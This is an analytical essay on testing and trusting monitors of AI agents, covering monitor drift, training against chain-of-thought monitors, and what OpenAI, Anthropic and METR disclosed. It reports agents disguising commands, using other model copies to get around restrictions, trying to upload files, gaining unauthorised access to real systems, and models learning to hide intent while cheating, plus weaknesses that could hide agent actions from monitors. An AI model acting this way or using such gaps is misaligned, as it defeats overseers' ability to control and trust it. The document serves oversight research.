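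New or less reliable tools can move failures to steps that the monitor doesn't check. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) simulated agents that could fail when they retrieved information, used a tool or wrote the final answer, then made retrieval and tools less reliable and the tasks more complex. After these changes, a monitor calibrated only on final answers left a failure risk of 10.4%, compared with 1.3% for one calibrated on whole runs. The whole-run monitor also intervened more often, in 64% of runs compared with 57%. The simulation didn't test real agents, but it illustrates how a monitor of answers can miss problems that start earlier.

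New users bring different requests, and even a change in the length of requests can affect a monitor's accuracy. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied small classifiers that read a model's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Classifiers trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. One reason is that averaging over a long text dilutes a few high scores. If ten suspicious tokens each score 1 and all others score 0, the average is 0.1 in a text of 100 tokens but 0.001 in a text of 10,000. Designs that use the highest score, or the highest average over a short window, did better. These classifiers detect misuse by people, not failures by agents, but any monitor that averages scores over a run can have the same problem.

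Changes in logging can break a monitor even when the agent behaves as before, as the image files did in Toronto. In the system Wu runs, a quality check divided the number of rated items by the number of input items and treated a low ratio as a sign that the software had failed to read the output. A new output format made this ratio meaningless. Four months later, the check discarded a correct report, and the owner received only an alert.

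### Training an agent against its monitor

The most troublesome change is training the agent to avoid setting off the monitor's alarms. The agent can learn either to stop misbehaving or to misbehave without showing the signs that the monitor detects, and the number of alarms falls in both cases.

This matters most for monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating can teach it to hide its intent while it continues to cheat. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) cite this work and warn that training a model directly on its reasoning may make that reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. They add that developers who use a monitor to find and repair flaws in their training environments may indirectly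 select, over several rounds of training, for models whose misbehaviour the monitor doesn't notice. An operator who keeps rewriting an agent's instructions until the alarms stop could have a similar effect.

A faulty reward can make a model's reasoning uninformative even if nobody trains the model against a monitor. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. For example, the instructions set a word limit, but the reward went to answers above it. The models did what the reward favoured in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained with correct rewards. Their reasoning was still mostly about how to follow the instructions, and a monitor that read it flagged only 18% of the violations.

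That monitor had access to the task and the reasoning but not the answer. A word counter would have caught every answer over the limit. This result is a reason to check the outcome directly where possible, rather than rely on the reasoning alone.

Training can also make reasoning more informative. Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer what the faulty reward favoured and added its description to the prompt during training. This raised their two measures of how well a monitor could use the reasoning by averages of 24 and 42 percentage points. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports improvements from training directly for monitorability, but does not establish how well they hold up under further training or deliberate evasion. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) advises against training on its own measures, since a model could learn to score well on them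 without becoming easier to monitor. Developers who train for monitorability should at least test the result with a measure they did not use in training.

Operators who rent a model may not know whether its reasoning was exposed to the reward function during training, and the developer may not know either. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the reasoning texts to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected two earlier models before anyone noticed it. For every new model version, an operator should therefore retest any monitor that reads reasoning, whatever the developer reports about the model's training.

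### When to test again

Agents and their surroundings change constantly, so an operator can't repeat every test after every change. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) deals with a similar problem in the stored procedures that agents reuse. A changed web address or software version matters only if a procedure depends on it, so the paper's tool records those dependencies and checks them. For a monitor, the operator can list the model, tools, log fields and types of task that the validation relied on. These events then call for a new test:

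| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, model version or temperature setting | Recalibrate on healthy runs, then measure recall on planted failures |
| New or changed tool | Plant faults in that tool |
| New product, customer group or typical input length | Run in shadow mode on the new traffic and measure false alarms separately |
| Changed log fields, status codes or output format | Replay known failures through the live system |
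| Training or prompt changes that used the monitor's verdicts | Compare alarms with outcome checks that played no part in the changes |
| Changed rule, judge model or alert route | Disable each rule in turn, and follow a planted failure to the reviewer |
| A failure that the monitor missed | Find out whether the evidence was in the trace, and test similar cases |

Returning the monitor to shadow mode for these tests would leave the agent unprotected. If the old version still works, it is safer to keep it active and run the new one beside it in shadow mode. After the change, the operator also needs to confirm which version is in force. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes a gateway that reports the saved version of its rules separately from the enforced one. Separate reports would have exposed a disconnected switch like Wu's.

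Some changes come without notice, such as a supplier's update to a tool. A regular test with a few planted failures can reveal these changes, but there is little evidence on how often to run one. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of medical AI, found that monitoring after deployment is widely recommended, but that standards for how often to review a system and when to act remain incomplete. An operator can base the interval on the possible damage. If a broken monitor could let through $10,000 of bad refunds a day, up to about $300,000 could be lost between monthly tests, compared with $10,000 between daily tests.

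## What developers disclose about their monitors and what outside reviewers conclude

AI developers use agents internally to write code and run experiments, and some have published accounts of how they monitor these agents. Outsiders can't test these systems in the ways described so far, so they can only compare the published figures with what those tests would require and read the conclusions of reviewers who had inside access.

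### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff used. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. It read everything the agent saw and did, including its tool calls and chain of thought, and people reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups.

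The monitor had caught agents disguising commands, calling other copies of the model to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not detected any real case of sabotage or scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor had read tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported.

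The number of alerts is good evidence of a low false-alarm rate. Even if "tens of millions" means only ten million and all 1,000 alerts were false, the false-alarm rate at the moderate level would be about 0.01%. At roughly that rate, half the alarms from a monitor with 90% recall would be real when one run in 10,000 fails.

But a monitor can also have few false alarms because it rarely raises any alarm, so the figure means little without recall. The lack of alerts at the highest level isn't evidence of good recall either, just as Wu couldn't infer recall from 12 quiet days. A review within 30 minutes could interrupt an agent that misbehaves over several hours, but it would come too late in a case like that of PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

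### What agreement with employee reports shows

Of these figures, only the comparison with employee reports bears on recall. Employees see the results of an agent's work as well as its trace, so they may notice failures that don't show in the trace. If the monitor had missed several of the failures they reported, OpenAI would have known that it was inadequate.

How much a perfect score proves depends on the number of reports. If the monitor flagged all $n$ of them, the 95% lower bound on its recall for incidents of that kind is $0.05^{1/n}$:

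| Employee reports, all flagged | Lower bound on recall for such incidents |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |

Even 100 reports would show nothing about incidents that employees don't notice. Suppose agents cause 200 incidents, 50 conspicuous and 150 subtle. The monitor flags all 50 conspicuous ones and 30 of the subtle ones, so its recall is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Employees report 20 incidents, all conspicuous, so the monitor has flagged every one and its agreement with employees is 100%.

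Capture–recapture would lead to the same mistake, estimating the total at 80 × 20 / 20 = 80 incidents, as if the monitor had missed none.

One reader of OpenAI's announcement objected that employee reports are a low bar and asked how the company tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The reader argued that without such tests, nobody could tell whether a category was empty because the monitor was robust or because nobody had tested it hard enough. A member of the monitoring team replied that a model would first have to come up with such an attack, and that the monitor should notice the planning because current models seemed unable to control their chain of thought. The team member added that testing the monitor with deliberate attacks was a high priority.

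The reply is reasonable for misconduct that takes planning. It doesn't cover an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake, because there is no plan to notice. It also makes the monitor's recall depend on a readable chain of thought, and further training can make the chain of thought less readable.

Another reader asked why OpenAI trusted its latest model to monitor itself, since a scheming model might not report its own misconduct. The team member agreed that this was a concern and said OpenAI checks each run several times with different monitors, including older models. These extra checks help if the newest model is hiding its own misconduct, but not if the trace contains no evidence of it.

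The counts also depend on how OpenAI grades severity. In one case, after an automated program asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began to answer with text that looked like instructions to do damage. OpenAI thought this was closer to extreme confusion than to a serious attempt at manipulation. A reader disagreed and thought the agent was trying to make the requests stop.

### How much of the traffic the monitor reads

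METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a group that assesses risks from advanced AI, later tested OpenAI's internal monitoring with deep access to the company's systems. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), METR estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5, or on models at least as powerful, qualified for monitoring.

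This doesn't contradict the earlier 99.9%. OpenAI's figure was for coding traffic in March, while METR's was for agent traffic from the stronger models and came out in October. But a reader who remembered only the first figure would have far too much confidence in the system. The monitor's recall over all failures is

$$\text{overall recall} = \text{share of failures in monitored runs} \times \text{recall on those failures}$$

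If failures are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, a monitor that catches 90% of the failures in monitored traffic catches between 68% and 85% of all failures. The true figure could be lower, because unusual set-ups are harder to connect to a monitor and more likely to fail in unusual ways.

METR also found several weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to avoid the monitor, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions. This is not evidence that any agent used them. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated the fixes. The exercise is close to what the reader had asked for in March, and the results support the objection.

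Anthropic has also had trouble identifying which runs to check. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside reviewer, and then found a fourth incident, from January.

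Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude read those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding four out of four known incidents gives a 95% interval for recall that starts at 40%. Even 40% is generous, because the people who designed the search already knew about all four. The number of transcripts doesn't improve the estimate. Auditing the 472 million unflagged transcripts would be impractical, because reviewers would have to read almost a quarter of them to show that the first stage had missed at most ten incidents. Planting incidents and checking whether the search finds them would take much less work.

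### Agreeing that risk is low without trusting the monitor

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour. It also claims that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway, though it calls mitigation "likely" for known misalignment and only "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour. Monitoring of internal use is one of these safeguards, and an appendix describes how Anthropic evaluated it.

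Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

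METR's agreement with Anthropic is therefore not evidence in favour of the monitor. The review was also fairly light, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

METR has reviewed such reports since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and it has often judged the conclusion separately from the evidence for it. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's earlier claim that the risk from models automating research was very low, and did not think the report adequately supported it. METR assessed the August version of that argument in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it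 plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

METR's broadest assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

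METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, so it did not think that monitoring and security at these companies could rule one out. It also concluded that agents lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust, which is reassuring but again depends on what the models were unable to do.

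A rough calculation shows why this matters for the future:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{means}) \times P(\text{motive, given means}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail, given an attempt})$$

If the three values are 1%, 10% and 50%, the risk is 0.05%, and it would be only 0.1% if the safeguards never worked. If a new model certainly has the means, the 1% becomes 100%, and the risk rises to 5% with the same safeguards. To bring it back to 0.05%, the safeguards would have to stop 99.5% of attempts instead of half, so evidence that was good enough for the weaker model would be far too weak for the new one. These numbers are invented, but METR did expect capabilities to make rogue deployments substantially more robust within months.

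METR described several limits of its assessment. Any company could withdraw before approving the release of its information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. Companies could also remove non-public details. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. These limits would tend to make the published account milder, so its criticisms are more informative than the absence of criticism on any point.

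### Problems that monitoring teams have in common

Some of these disclosures have gaps because the companies themselves lack the information. Rao, Keller and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compiled the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. According to *NIST AI 800-4* (2026) by the software vendor Airia, they held three workshops with more than 200 experts from universities, companies and over ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers.

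*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes problems including missing ground truth, fragmented logs and drift, a gradual change in a system's behaviour or inputs. The paper's workshops and literature review can establish that these problems are widespread, but not how much they reduce recall.

Fragmented logs can make it hard to calculate even the simplest figure in a disclosure, the share of agent runs that the monitor reads. In the headphones run, the agent's software, the order database and the payment service may each keep a separate log. If the logs share no identifier, nobody can reliably reassemble the run. A company with hundreds of such systems may not know how many agent runs it has, so it can't calculate that share. This may be one reason METR's estimate for OpenAI spans 19 percentage points.

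NIST (2026) also lists open questions, including how often to monitor, how monitoring relates to auditing, and how to combine automated monitoring with human checks. Until there are accepted answers, each developer will choose its own, so two companies' figures may not be comparable.

### Publishing the evidence or keeping it confidential

The October review provides a strong argument for publication. Anthropic's public evidence made its monitoring look better than the internal evidence did, so readers who relied on the public evidence would have been too optimistic. This can happen without bad faith, because the most revealing examples of a monitor's failures are also the most sensitive.

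*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues more generally that talk of verification and auditing is premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that somebody could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Cotra adds that nobody can develop standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. For monitors, this means an auditor can confirm a figure such as "99.9% covered" before anyone has agreed what evidence would show that a monitor is good.

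Developers have reasons to withhold some details. Publishing a monitor's exact rules, thresholds and unfixed gaps would help people who want to misuse an agent, and a future model might learn them from its training data. Planted failures become less useful once models have trained on them. Traces can contain customers' data and employees' private work.

Commercial secrecy is a separate reason for withholding evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That concern is serious for evidence about how a company speeds up its research, but much weaker for a monitor's recall, because knowing it would do little to help a competitor train a better model.

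Disclosing failures can also make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the failures that Anthropic disclosed in August, including one in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. A company that never looked for such agents would have nothing to disclose. Common reporting rules would reduce this disadvantage by requiring every company to look.

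Even publishing the share of traffic that a monitor reads is disputed. One reader of OpenAI's announcement worried that a model could use the figure to plan how to evade the monitor, but conceded that a sufficiently capable model would probably assume that everything was monitored. The member of OpenAI's team replied that, as far as they knew, other developers were doing worse, and that making monitoring normal across the industry seemed more important. This is a persuasive argument for publishing a total such as 99.9%, but less so for publishing a list of the systems that the monitor doesn't read. A company could give that list to a reviewer and publish it once it had closed the gaps.

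Under METR's agreement with Anthropic for the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These disclosures show readers where the public case is incomplete. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, though, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

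### What an outsider would need

Most of what an outsider needs is a set of counts, which a developer could publish without revealing how to evade the monitor:

1. **Coverage.** The number of runs in the period, the share that the monitor read, and which types of agent and model the total includes.
2. **Known failures.** How many failures the developer used to test the monitor, how many of them were planted, and who decided that they were failures without using the monitor's verdict.
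3. **Detection.** Failures caught and missed, and successful runs flagged, for each kind of failure and level of severity, at the threshold in actual use. The same counts for a simple rule, such as a limit on steps.
4. **Unflagged runs.** How many of these reviewers read, how they chose them, and how many failures they found.
5. **Response.** The time from the action to the alarm and from the alarm to a human decision, and how often the response prevented harm.
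6. **Date and version.** When the tests took place, on which agent and monitor, and what has changed since.
7. **Missing evidence.** What kind of evidence the developer withheld, and a statement from a reviewer who has seen it on whether it makes the monitor look better or worse.
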